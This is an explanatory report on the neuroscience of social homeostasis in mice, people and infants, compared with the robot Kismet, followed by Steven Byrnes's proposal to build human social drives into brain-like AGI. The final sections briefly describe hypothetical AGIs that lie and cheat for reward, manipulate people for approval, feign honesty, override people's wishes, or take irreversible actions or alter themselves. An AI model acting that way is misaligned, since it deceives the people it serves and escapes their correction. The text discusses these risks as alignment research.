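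Some of Matthews and Tye's best evidence came from dopamine neurons in the brainstem of male mice. After a day of isolation, these neurons responded more strongly to an unfamiliar mouse. Artificially activating them made mice more sociable, but mice that were alone during the activation avoided the place where it happened. Silencing the neurons made isolated mice less interested in company and had no effect on mice that lived in groups. Matthews and Tye conclude that these neurons produce an unpleasant state which drives the animal towards others, and that a separate dopamine pathway makes company rewarding. If so, the need for company resembles hunger, where researchers have also had to distinguish the unpleasantness of the need from the attraction of food. In 2019, they could "only speculate" about which neurons formed the detector, the control centre and the effectors.

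### Ten hours alone

Mice cannot report whether they feel lonely, so in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) studied 40 healthy adults with active social lives. Each spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day they fasted for ten hours, and a third day served as a baseline. Each evening they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite social activities, their favourite foods, and flowers.

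Thirty-six of the 40 felt lonelier after the day alone. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after the fast, and it varied more from person to person.

The researchers focused mainly on a small part of the midbrain that is rich in dopamine neurons and responds when people crave food or drugs. They located it in two ways, by its anatomy and by finding the spots in each person's midbrain that responded most to reward and novelty. The table compares the responses after the two kinds of deprivation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the kind of deprivation had no effect.

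| How they located the region | Food pictures | Social pictures |
|---|---|---|
| By anatomy | Stronger after fasting (p = 0.002) | No clear difference (p = 0.50) |
| By response to reward and novelty | Stronger after fasting (p = 0.001) | Stronger after isolation (p = 0.01) |

The result for food holds either way, but the one for company depends on the second method.

Surprisingly, neither kind of deprivation significantly increased the midbrain's response to what the person lacked, compared with the baseline day. Instead, isolation reduced the response to food, and fasting seemed to reduce the response to company. Tomova and colleagues suggest that deprivation narrows a person's motivation to the missing thing. Kismet's gaze worked similarly, since it responded less to toys when the robot was seeking people. The comparison with the baseline day is uncertain, though, because people ate and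 socialized as they liked that day, and some may have arrived at the scanner hungry or short of company.

The researchers also examined the pattern of activity across the region. They trained a program to distinguish food pictures from flowers using scans of fasting people, then used it to distinguish social pictures from flowers. It was right 54.2% of the time after isolation and 53.4% on the baseline day, compared with 50% for guessing. The two figures do not differ significantly, so this test gives little evidence that isolation made the brain's response to company more like its response to food. In a more direct comparison, however, the pattern for social pictures after isolation resembled the pattern for food after fasting more than it resembled the pattern for food on the baseline day. Elsewhere in the brain, the two cravings mostly involved different areas.

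The experiment shows that a day alone makes sociable people want company, and it modestly supports the idea of a shared midbrain signal. It provides much less evidence about a set point, because the researchers did not vary the length of isolation or measure whether people made up for lost company afterwards.

*Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* reports that people's desire for contact grew with the number of hours they spent alone, and their hunger grew with the number of hours since they had eaten. The effects of going without food were almost twice as large as those of isolation. Hungry people didn't report more loneliness, and lonely people didn't report more hunger.

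### Isolation and reunion in the mouse

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, could intervene much more directly. Working in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, they took adult female mice that lived with their sisters and kept them apart for up to five days. They then reunited the sisters for ten minutes and measured how much the mice interacted. They left out males, which tend to fight or try to mate in these conditions.

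The longer the sisters had been apart, the more time they spent together when they met. The researchers saw this "rebound" in all six strains of mice they tested, though it was weak in some and strong in others. It faded as the reunion went on, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. The isolated mice did not investigate objects more than usual, which suggests they wanted company specifically.

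The researchers then recorded the activity of individual neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons became active when a mouse was alone, fell silent soon after her sister arrived, and resumed when the sister left. These "isolation neurons" were more active in mice that showed a stronger rebound. Another group, the "reunion neurons", did the reverse. About 80% of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so they could switch the isolation neurons off.

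To find out whether these neurons cause the behaviour, the researchers used light to activate or silence them.

| Intervention | Effect on social behaviour |
|---|---|
| Activate isolation neurons in group-housed mice | More interaction |
| Activate isolation neurons before a meeting | A rebound, larger after longer activation |
| Silence isolation neurons in isolated mice | Smaller rebound |
| Activate reunion neurons in isolated mice | Smaller rebound |
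| Activate reunion neurons in group-housed mice | No change |
| Silence reunion neurons during a reunion | No change |

Mice also avoided a chamber where the light activated their isolation neurons, and preferred one where it activated their reunion neurons.

These interventions make the study the strongest evidence so far that a mammal's brain contains something like a drive for company. The result in the last row is a weak point, because silencing a satiety signal should have prolonged the rebound but didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have silenced too few of the neurons, or that other mechanisms also produce satiety.

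In an article for general readers, The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Dulac compares the circuit to a counter that tracks how much an animal needs to restore. That fits the way the rebound grows over the first few days, but it fits less well with how quickly the need disappears. A mouse that is content after one hour with her sister has not made up for five days of lost company. The need seems more like an alarm that gets louder during isolation and turns off when her sister returns. Dulac also makes this comparison in Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave company*, where she describes the brain of an isolated prisoner as sending a "danger signal".

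The distinction matters because a set point implies that an animal can have too much of something as well as too little, and this study found no sign that mice can have too much company. Activating the reunion neurons in mice that already had company did not make them withdraw. The rebound stopped growing after the fifth day, so the need has a ceiling, as Kismet's drive did at 2000.

How isolation affects eating is less settled. In Liu's study, isolated mice lost weight, and activating one of the pathways from the isolation neurons made mice eat less. But *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that a short period of isolation made mice eat more, and that the mice that ate the most also sought the most company. The needs for food and company probably interact in more than one way. Matthews and Tye describe isolated mice that kept eating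 when another mouse appeared, either because they were hungry or because experimenters had activated their hunger neurons.

### Soft cloth

Kismet detected company with its cameras. Liu and colleagues tested which sense mice use to detect it. Blind and sighted mice of the same strain had similar rebounds, so the mice weren't relying on vision. Mice that could not detect certain pheromones also behaved normally. In another test, a perforated wall divided the cage, so sisters could hear and smell each other but hardly touch. After three days, their rebound was as large as if they had lived in separate cages.

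Touch did affect the rebound. A drug that dulls touch made it last longer, as if the mice took longer to notice that they had company. Mice that had lacked certain touch-sensitive neurons since birth had a weaker rebound, perhaps because being alone had never felt so different from having company.

The researchers then offered mice a choice between a bare tunnel and one lined with soft cloth. After a day alone, mice of the most sociable strain preferred the cloth. Thirty trips through the cloth tunnel, but not the bare one, reduced their rebound at the next reunion. In a recording of 42 neurons, soft cloth quietened over 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about a third of the reunion neurons. A less sociable strain showed no preference for cloth, so touch may matter less to some mice than to others.

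The mouse result resembles Kismet's response to the plush cow. In both cases, the need responds to a simple sign of company, and an object that provides the sign can partly satisfy it. The result is therefore evidence against treating Kismet's response as a mistake that only a crude robot would make.

Liu and colleagues took the idea for the tunnels from Harry Harlow. In the 1950s, Harlow separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Even when only the wire mother provided milk, the infants spent most of the day clinging to the cloth one. This showed that contact mattered in its own right. Many psychologists of the time, following drive-reduction theories like Hull's, had believed that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers relieve hunger.

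The cloth satisfied the infants' urge to cling, but they couldn't learn from it how to behave with other monkeys. Monkeys that grew up with only artificial mothers became socially inept adults, and many of the females neglected or attacked their own young. Harlow found that regular play with other infants prevented much of the damage.

### When isolation lasts

*Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs*, a 2025 review from Dulac's laboratory, describes growing evidence that homeostatic processes regulate social interaction as they do eating, drinking and sleep. Most of that evidence comes from short periods of isolation. According to *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, isolation has much the same effects on behaviour whether it lasts an hour or a week. After about two weeks, different effects emerge and worsen with time.

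Lee and colleagues report that flies, rodents and people often become aggressive, anxious or avoidant after long isolation. *The (un-)Social Brain in Isolation* describes similar withdrawal in monkeys that spent their early lives alone, though in some cases it was reversible. These effects are hard to explain with a simple set point like the one for food, which would make an animal want company more, or at least no less, the longer it went without.

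Lee and colleagues explain this as a fall in the set point. If an animal used to six hours of company a day got none for a month, its brain would stop correcting for the shortage and lower the set point to, say, one hour. When the animal returned to its group, the usual six hours would be five too many, and it would try to get away. *Individual differences in social homeostasis* similarly suggests that an extreme or prolonged experience could create a new set point.

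A newer study suggests a different explanation. Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026), in *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, found that mice isolated for a long period when young were less motivated to approach others and more fearful and watchful around them. The researchers traced the loss of motivation to a particular pathway between two brain areas. A lower set point should make an animal content with less company, but it would not obviously make the animal afraid. Fear looks more like a second process that competes with the need for company. If so, the need itself might be as strong as before.

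Age and sex complicate the findings further. *Oxytocin neurons mediate the effect of social isolation via the VTA circuits* reports that a week alone in adolescence still produced an ordinary rebound. Tye told Knowable Magazine that male mice become antisocial after two weeks alone, whereas the females she has studied so far become more and more sociable. In work at Northwestern University and the Salk Institute, isolation made male mice drink more alcohol and females drink less (Schamisso, 2026, *Loneliness can rewire the brain to drive alcohol consumption*). Since Liu's experiments used only females and much of Tye's earlier work used only males, their results are hard to combine into one account of how mice respond to isolation.

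The evidence from lonely people is mostly correlational. In Tomova's experiment, participants who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after the day alone, and their midbrains responded less to pictures of company. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, a 2022 review, found a similar dampening in other studies. The comparison with hunger would predict the reverse. Long loneliness may blunt the need for company, but people whose brains respond weakly to rewards may also be more likely to become lonely. Tomova's lonelier participants also responded less to food, which fits the second explanation. *An idiographic network approach to modeling daily loneliness and paranoia in psychosis* found no day-to-day link between feeling lonely and seeking company, but it followed only a small group of people with psychosis, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

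Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026), in a review also called *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, add a "dynamic range" around the set point, within which social contact can vary without causing any correction. Kismet's homeostatic regime was a range of this kind, but in Cressy's model the limits move with experience. Moderate, manageable stress widens the range, while monotony and severe stress narrow it. For example, young monkeys that spent six separate hours away from their mothers later explored more and had lower levels of a stress hormone.

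The model can accommodate most of the awkward findings, but this flexibility is also a weakness. In this account, an isolated animal that seeks company is correcting a deficit, one that avoids company has a lower set point, and one that does neither has a wider range. Testing the model would require measuring the set point and range before isolating an animal, and predicting what the animal will do. Cressy and colleagues call for long-term studies that could separate changes in set point from changes in range. For now, there is good evidence for a need that grows during short isolation and fades with contact, but poor evidence that the brain defends a fixed quantity.

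### What infants respond to

Breazeal modelled Kismet on human infants rather than mice, so research on infants is the fairer comparison for some of its features. The best match is its face detector. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues slowly moved head-shaped boards in front of babies about an hour old. The babies' eyes followed a board showing a simple face further than one showing the same features scrambled.

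Johnson and John Morton proposed that babies are born with a crude detector for the arrangement of eyes and mouth, which directs their gaze towards faces, and that a separate system then learns from what they see. Teresa Farroni, Johnson and others later found that newborns preferred face-like patterns when the features were darker than the background, but not when the researchers reversed light and dark. Kismet's template depended on the same contrast. Other researchers think the newborn's detector is even simpler. Francesca Simion, Chiara Turati and colleagues showed that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, whether or not they look like faces.

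Babies also turn away from too much stimulation. In a 1977 study, Tiffany Field asked mothers of babies a few months old to try hard to keep their baby's attention. The mothers became more active, and the babies looked at them less. When she asked the mothers to imitate their babies instead, the mothers were less active and the babies looked at them more. She later reported that babies' heart rates tended to rise just before they looked away and to settle afterwards. Kismet turns its head away from vigorous movement, which fits these findings well.

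This kind of overload lasts seconds, whereas social homeostasis works over hours and days. A baby who looks away from an over-eager parent still needs more company that day, and may look back almost at once. Kismet's social drive tracked both with a single number, so brief, vigorous swaying could leave the robot with a surplus of company. Hiolle's robots, which kept arousal separate from any need for company, are closer to the biology in this respect.

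Edward Tronick's still-face experiment of 1978 tested what happens when a partner is present but stops responding. Each mother played with her baby as usual, then faced the baby for a few minutes without speaking or changing her expression. The babies, aged one to four months, smiled and tried to get their mothers' attention. When this failed, they became wary and eventually turned away. Many later studies have also found that babies smile less, look at their partner less and show more signs of distress.

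Kismet's outward behavior might have been much the same as the babies'. A motionless face would probably not have registered with its social drive, so the robot would have become sad and started searching. But it would have reacted the same way to an empty room, whereas the babies distinguished an unresponsive mother from an absent one.

In 1985, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen tested whether babies notice when their mother moves but doesn't respond to them. Babies of about two months interacted with their mothers over a live video link, then saw a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. She moved and smiled as much as before, but no longer in response to the baby, and the babies became puzzled or upset. Some later attempts to repeat this with young babies succeeded and others failed, so the finding is less secure than the still-face result. The recording would have satisfied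 Kismet's social drive as well as the live video.

### Kismet's drives point by point

Two things are alike in function if they do the same job, and alike in mechanism if they do it in the same way. If they are alike in neither, they share only a label, such as "social" or "infant-like".

| Feature | In Kismet | In animals and people | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | A timer raises the social drive | The need grows over hours alone | Function, and loosely mechanism |
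| Satiation | Engaging with a face lowers the drive | Contact quietens the isolation neurons | Function, and loosely mechanism |
| Overload | Too much movement makes the robot turn away | Babies look away from an overactive partner | Function |
| Face detection | A fixed template of light and dark | Newborns follow face-like patterns | Function, and partly mechanism |
| Touch | Has no effect on the drive | Tells a mouse that she has company | Function only, since Kismet used sight for this |
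| Particular individuals | Any face will do | Partners and siblings matter more than strangers | Name |
| Age | The drive never changes | Needs and reactions change as the animal develops | Name |
| Learning | The designer sets every weight | Experience alters what the animal seeks and tolerates | Name |
| How another fares | Has no effect on the drive | Some animals help others in trouble | Name |

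The mechanisms in the first two rows are alike, but only in their general form. In both the mouse and Kismet, contact sets off a process that inhibits the need. Many regulators work this way, including those for thirst and sleep. Breazeal took the design from general theories of motivation, so she did not anticipate a discovery about company in particular.

The differences in the lower half of the table are more fundamental because they concern what counts as company. Kismet treated every face as interchangeable, but male prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, respond differently to different companions. Matthews and Tye describe an experiment in which three days away from a female partner reduced the males' production of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonds, while three days away from a brother did not. In Liu's mice, the reunion neurons responded more to a returning sister than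 to an unfamiliar female. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer showed in 1980 that human newborns prefer their mother's voice to another woman's. A set point for total contact can't explain why someone with plenty of company still misses one particular person.

A baby's tendency to follow face-like patterns weakens in the second month, by which time the baby is learning what faces look like. The innate detector therefore only has to be good enough to start that learning. Kismet never matured, so its crude template had to identify people for as long as the robot ran, which is a much harder job.

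Early experience may also affect how much company a person needs. Cressy and colleagues cite studies in which infants in hunter-gatherer societies spent up to 90% of their time in physical contact with someone, compared with 18% in a Western sample. They predict that the hunter-gatherer group will have higher set points. Nobody has measured this, and the two groups differ in many other ways. In Kismet, social experience could not change the set point of the social drive.

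The last row matters most for any comparison with human social instincts. Kismet's social drive took no account of how a person felt, but some animals seem to react when another is in trouble. Lee and colleagues mention rats that quickly free a cagemate from a narrow tube, and call this "perhaps a demonstration of empathy". The rats are also more likely to help others of a familiar strain. In people, a similar response may start very early. Marvin Simner reported in 1971 that newborns cried more when they heard another newborn crying than when they heard an equally loud artificial cry.

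None of this proves that the rats or the babies care how the other feels. A baby's cry may simply be an unpleasant sound. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that rats might open the tube because they want company, and the trapped rat is the only company available. If so, a need for contact is enough to produce a rescue without concern for the trapped rat. A robot with a social drive like Kismet's and the ability to learn might then open the tube too, even if it held only a plush cow.

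## The proposal to give brain-like AGI human social instincts

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, wants such machines to care how others feel. A robot that freed a trapped rat only because it wanted company might leave the next rat trapped once it had enough company. Byrnes proposes to work out which innate drives make people compassionate, and then to build an edited version of those drives into the AGI.

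Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Today's strongest AI systems are language models, which get most of their knowledge from text people wrote. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning throughout its life and to develop new ideas from scratch, as people did when they invented language and science. He also expects that, without the right drives, it would lie and cheat for reward with no concern for human welfare.

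### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and builds its concepts from experience. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which supply innate drives such as those that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the Learning Subsystem can learn almost anything, and the Steering Subsystem sets its goals.

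The Steering Subsystem influences learning through reward, by which Byrnes means a signal in the brain, not an object such as cheese. A concept that is active just before a reward signal becomes attractive, and Byrnes calls this attraction a desire. For example, a hungry mouse that eats cheese comes to want cheese. If eating it stopped producing reward signals, the desire would fade, because the brain keeps updating its desires throughout life.

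A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, which its programmers could design however they liked. Most proposals for safe AGI start from a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to make the machine pursue it. Byrnes calls this "controlled AGI". A "social-instinct AGI" would instead be given an edited version of human drives, and its goals would develop from those drives and its experience. People would trust it because they understood that process, even though nobody had specified its goals. The process sometimes produces kindness in humans, but there is no example of a controlled AGI in nature. Byrnes recommends research on both approaches but is now much more pessimistic about controlled AGI.

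### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose a woman winces when she reads in a text message that her friend has broken a wrist. She hasn't seen the injury or heard a cry. Her understanding of the message is a pattern of activity in her cortex, made up of concepts she has learned. Byrnes compares such concepts to a vast number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One entry may stand for her friend and another for pain, but nothing marks them as such, so it is not obvious how a fixed circuit in her hypothalamus could respond to the right ones.

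Her genes can't have wired the circuit to the neurons that represent this friend, because those neurons acquired that meaning only after the two women met. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't help much either. A learning algorithm needs a teaching signal, so something would already have to indicate that the friend was in pain. Breazeal never had this problem with Kismet, because she wrote both the releasers and the affective tags attached to them.

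Byrnes's proposed solution has four parts:

1. **Innate detectors.** Simple circuits in the brainstem respond to things like the scuttling of a spider. Others respond to human faces, voices, movement and touch. Any of these can switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).
2. **Short-term predictors.** These learn which activity in the cortex goes with an innate reaction. After a few frights, the word "spider" predicts the fright, and the prediction can then trigger the reaction by itself. In the same way, a friend's name on a screen can switch on the flag.
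3. **Control of attention.** When a spider appears, the brainstem forces attention onto it, and the predictors learn from what the person is attending to. Otherwise, someone who was daydreaming about a singer when the spider ran past might learn to fear the singer.
4. **Brief empathetic simulation.** The thought "she has a broken wrist" overlaps with "I have a broken wrist", so it produces a faint version of the same reaction. When the flag comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. The Steering Subsystem can therefore treat any feeling that the cortex signals at that moment as the other person's.

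In the example, the friend's name switches on the flag, and the thought of the wrist produces a faint signal of pain. The Steering Subsystem now has two signals its fixed circuits can use, one for a person and one for pain, although it has no circuit for wrists or text messages. Yoshida and Man's agents did something loosely similar when they interpreted a partner's expression with a decoder they had trained on their own expressions.

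The prediction also has to produce real reward or punishment, or the reaction wouldn't last. If the thought of an absent friend's pain only predicted punishment, the brain would soon learn that no punishment followed, and the thought would stop being unpleasant. Byrnes makes the same point about spiders, noting that people don't feel safe from one just because they have closed their eyes. In his model, the predictors feed into the circuits that calculate reward, so thinking of the friend's pain is itself unpleasant every time.

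Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems, the detectors and the short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the other two parts and calls the specific social circuits he builds from them speculative. Nobody has found the flag in a brain. His best guess for its location is the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues found neurons that respond to isolation. To find the flag, he suggests locating an innate face detector and then examining the cells it connects to.

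### One circuit for compassion and pride

Byrnes proposes that a single circuit uses these signals to produce much of human social motivation. His description amounts roughly to

R = F × I × P

R is the reward. F is positive if the brain classes the other person as a friend and negative if it classes them as an enemy. I is how important the person seems, which depends on how much the encounter raises one's physiological arousal. P is how pleased the person seems, and is negative if they are suffering. The numbers below are invented.

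| Situation | F | I | P | Reward | Byrnes's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend is in pain | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 | Sympathy |
| A slight acquaintance is in the same pain | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | Sympathy |
| A close friend is pleased with you | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.40 | Approval |
| A rival is in pain | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.40 | Schadenfreude |
| A rival is annoyed with you | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.40 | Provocation |

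Sympathy and approval follow the same rule, but with approval the other person is thinking about you. Byrnes points out that people are often thinking about you when the circuit fires most strongly, for instance just after they have turned and made eye contact.

He believes that separate circuits produce love, play and loneliness, and for loneliness he cites the work on isolated mice. He sees basically no use for such drives in making an AGI safe, though he would probably make it somewhat rewarding for the AGI to pay attention to people.

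### Sympathy reward and the temptation to look away

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes sympathy reward, a drive that makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, even at a distance, so people want to help. Byrnes thinks this drive is also part of why broader moral principles, such as preventing suffering, appeal to us.

But helping is only one way to stop the unpleasantness. A man whose colleague is depressed could instead avoid her or think about something else. He could also see her as a case rather than a person, decide that she brought it on herself, tell himself that she doesn't matter much, or persuade himself that she is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever *do* pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they do so because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, because anxiety keeps drawing their attention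 back, and because of other drives, such as love.

Sympathy can also be misdirected, as in Byrnes's example of someone who wastes effort on the welfare of teddy bears. People can exploit sympathy by pretending to be upset. It can also lead someone to relieve one person's distress at another's expense, or to override what people want. For example, someone moved by this drive alone would have reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink.

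A reader suggested experiments to test parts of the theory, such as measuring facial muscles while people switch between admiring and condemning the same person. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result, because nobody knows exactly what a participant is thinking or how facial expressions relate to the circuits. He would trust tracing the circuits themselves more. His caution is reasonable, but it means the theory currently rests mostly on how well it fits everyday experience and general knowledge of the brain.

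### Approval reward and the wish to be liked

Approval reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of talking to Zoe. If she seems to feel good, you feel good, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. He traces a lot of behaviour to this drive, including following norms, seeking credit and avoiding blame.

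It also works when nobody is watching. People imagine what a friend, Jesus or even a cartoon character would think of them, and the thought is rewarding or painful in itself. Byrnes thinks this is how pride and a stable self-image develop. They matter for AGI because someone who takes pride in being honest has a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on the consequences.

A reader of *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) doubted that approval could explain how people start enforcing a norm. Sympathy for victims might explain why people first punished harmful acts, but they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing unfashionable clothes. Byrnes agreed that this was a good objection and suggested that such social dynamics first arise from non-social causes.

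Byrnes thinks weak approval and sympathy rewards are basically what makes someone a sociopath. But a strong approval reward is also dangerous, because a very powerful AGI that wanted admiration could get more of it by manipulating people's minds than by deserving it.

### The 2026 plan

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers what would happen if programmers gave a powerful AGI both sympathy and approval reward. With sympathy alone, the AGI would try to maximize pleasure, perhaps by "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips". Approval reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AGI care about norms and what people actually want.

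Byrnes presents his worries as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. An AGI far cleverer than everyone else would have no such fear, so its honesty might disappear. The optimist answers that Byrnes also worries about lying to people who wouldn't mind, yet disagrees openly with people who will think less of him for it, and that pride in being honest explains this better than fear of disapproval. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

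The pessimist also expects the desire for human pleasure to gradually override respect for norms, for instance by shifting the norms. The optimist replies that sympathy does nothing if it is weak enough and overwhelms everything else if it is strong enough, so some strength in between should be useful and safe. The pessimist points out that this is not a proof, because sympathy might start to override people's wishes before it was strong enough to do much good. In that case, no strength would be both useful and safe.

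Byrnes then asks how an AGI might come to take pride in honesty. He describes two routes, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends admire wine experts, so he becomes one to please them. On the "desire-first" route, Bob first loves wine, then comes to admire others who know about it, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes prefers the second route for AGI. A machine that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to *seem* honest, since that is what gets the approval. If it instead disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things, it might come to admire truth-seekers and take pride in telling people the truth.

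His favourite plan is therefore a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the dangers of more advanced AI and discuss the options with people. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but the other plans he can think of seem even worse.

The post also describes what programmers would have to build:

- **Concepts of emotion that the reward function can use.** The AGI could have human-like emotions and recognize them in others, or programmers could look inside the trained system and label its concepts of emotion. Byrnes leans towards the second option. Writing the concepts by hand would probably fail, because their links to sights, sounds and situations have to come from learning.
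- **Attention to people.** Conventional software could detect faces and speech, as innate circuits do in the brain.
- **Experience that triggers the rewards.** Videos of people could supply this for sympathy. Approval would require conversations with real people who judge what the AGI does.

Programmers could label the AGI's concepts instead of copying the brain's solution to the grounding problem, but the labels might not stay accurate. A reader of one of Byrnes's earlier posts pointed out that an AGI's concepts could change as it learned, so that an innate reaction no longer matched the concept it was meant for. Byrnes agreed that this could happen and doubted that anyone could fix it directly, since the system would have no independent way to check what the concept now meant.

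### Why not raise it in a loving family?

Byrnes argues against the idea that an AGI could learn to be good just by being raised like a human child. He points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection, and that these stories often end with the animal injuring someone. *Endogenous alignment* (2026) explains that rewards and punishments can teach a child to say "please" and not to hit because the child already has instincts that make this training work.

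Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, made a similar argument in an old blog post. Children are designed to respond to kind but firm parents. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would still pursue that goal even if it were raised kindly. Programmers who wanted the machine to become kind in response to kindness would have to design that response, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to make it kind however it was treated.

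Jilk and colleagues (2017) also put instincts first, proposing to reverse-engineer human social drives, install them in an AGI and then raise it in a loving family. One of them has since written that this approach no longer seems adequate, partly because the drives are so hard to reverse-engineer that an AGI probably won't have them.

All three therefore reject upbringing as a substitute for drives, but they give it different roles. Jilk and colleagues make it central, while Yudkowsky would rather not depend on it. Byrnes thinks a family would probably work once the drives were in place, but doubts that it is necessary or practical. He estimates that a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times faster than a person, and could then get 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training also required 5,000 hours of live conversation, that alone would take 30 weeks without a break, and less careful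 competitors would skip it. It would help to have several copies talk to different people at once, but Byrnes would rather have the AGI learn mostly by watching videos, which can run at any speed. Unlike parents, programmers might also be able to choose which people in the videos it admired.

In January 2026 Byrnes added another reason not to rely on an AGI's childhood. Parents can shape a child's behaviour while the child lives with them, but a child who grows up and moves to a distant city often settles into different habits. An AGI that keeps learning would likewise adapt to the real world according to its drives. He doesn't dismiss childhood altogether, because an AGI might take irreversible actions, or alter itself, before its early habits wore off.

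The wolves and chimpanzees show that affection isn't enough, but they differ from children in much more than their social drives, so they can't show which drives are missing. Harlow's monkeys support the other half of Byrnes's view, that instincts aren't enough either. They presumably had normal monkey instincts but still became socially inept without company.

### Cannell's alternative: a few drives and a lot of learning

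Jacob Cannell, who has debated the subject with Byrnes online, thinks people need far fewer innate social drives than Byrnes suggests. He thinks they learn social skills through curiosity and empowerment, combined with altruism or empathy. He describes empowerment as the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about the future state of the world. A robot with four actions that reliably lead to four different results has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, while a robot whose actions all lead to the same result has none.

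Friends and influence help a person achieve more, so a child who wants empowerment would learn to value status, much as people learn to value money. Cannell explains guilt as regret that arises from empathy, and revenge as planning while angry. His main argument for empowerment as a motivation is that the real world rarely provides rewards like a video game score, so drives such as hunger can't by themselves train a brain to do everything people do.

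Byrnes replies that people seek revenge because they want it badly, not because they have worked out that it is useful, and sometimes pursue it even when it ruins everything else they care about. He also argues that desires for status, fairness and revenge seem well suited to life in small groups of hunter-gatherers, which suggests that they evolved for it. Finally, the strength of social drives varies greatly between people, including sociopaths and people with autism, and people in both groups can be very capable, so general competence doesn't seem to require the usual set of social drives.

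Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether curiosity would make an AGI study people. Byrnes thinks the AGI could spend forever studying the colours of pebbles or the patterns that a simple computer program produces, unless an innate drive directed its attention to people. Cannell replies that empowerment avoids this problem, since studying such patterns gives an agent no more influence over the world.

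Cannell and Byrnes agree on several points. Cannell accepts that anger and empathy have some innate circuitry, and Byrnes is open to the idea that a few circuits explain most social behaviour. Both think an AGI could be highly capable without empathy, so its designers would have to add it deliberately. Cannell also expects the empathy system to be more fragile than the general learning system. Byrnes's point about sociopaths counts against explaining *all* social motivation by empowerment, but it is consistent with Cannell's view, since a sociopath could have weak empathy. If Cannell is right, designers would have fewer circuits to copy but would still have to solve the grounding problem for empathy.

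### Incomplete copies and unfamiliar minds

Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to copy the human drives completely. He suggests a more realistic hope is to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. But an incomplete copy could be much worse than a complete one. By his account, an AGI with sympathy but no approval reward would ruthlessly maximize pleasure.

He also wants to leave out some drives, such as those behind spite, teenage rebellion and the lust for power. In the formula above, designers could stop F from ever becoming negative, so that the AGI treated nobody as an enemy. He thinks the circuits for compassion and spite are separable, but warns that if the AGI recognizes emotions by briefly simulating them, it may fail to recognize one that it never has. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training, or a way of recognizing emotions that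 differs from people's.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations don't need to resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour every time the AI actually gets a chance to go rogue. This standard is easier in one way, because designers wouldn't have to reproduce compassion. But they would still need to know how the AI would behave in situations they couldn't safely test.

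Human-like drives would help people predict an AGI's behaviour only up to a point. People could predict its behaviour from their own if it were within the human range in every respect, but Byrnes is sure that it won't be. It will probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might simulate ten times as many neurons as a human brain has. He doesn't know whether greater intelligence would change its motives, and notes that some very clever people have been kind and others awful. Designers would therefore need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and nobody has one.

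The AGI's values could also change as it learned. Fixing some of them, such as the belief that torture is bad, would prevent moral progress and might make the system brittle when its understanding of the world changed. If designers fixed none, they couldn't predict what values it would end up with. Byrnes has pointed out that people already accept this uncertainty when they leave the future to the next generation. A critic replied that this has worked because earlier generations lacked the technology to make mistakes that later ones couldn't undo. Byrnes agreed that relying on one very powerful AGI would be an irreversible gamble, and said he was looking for the "least bad option".

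## Whether designed social drives could guide such an AGI

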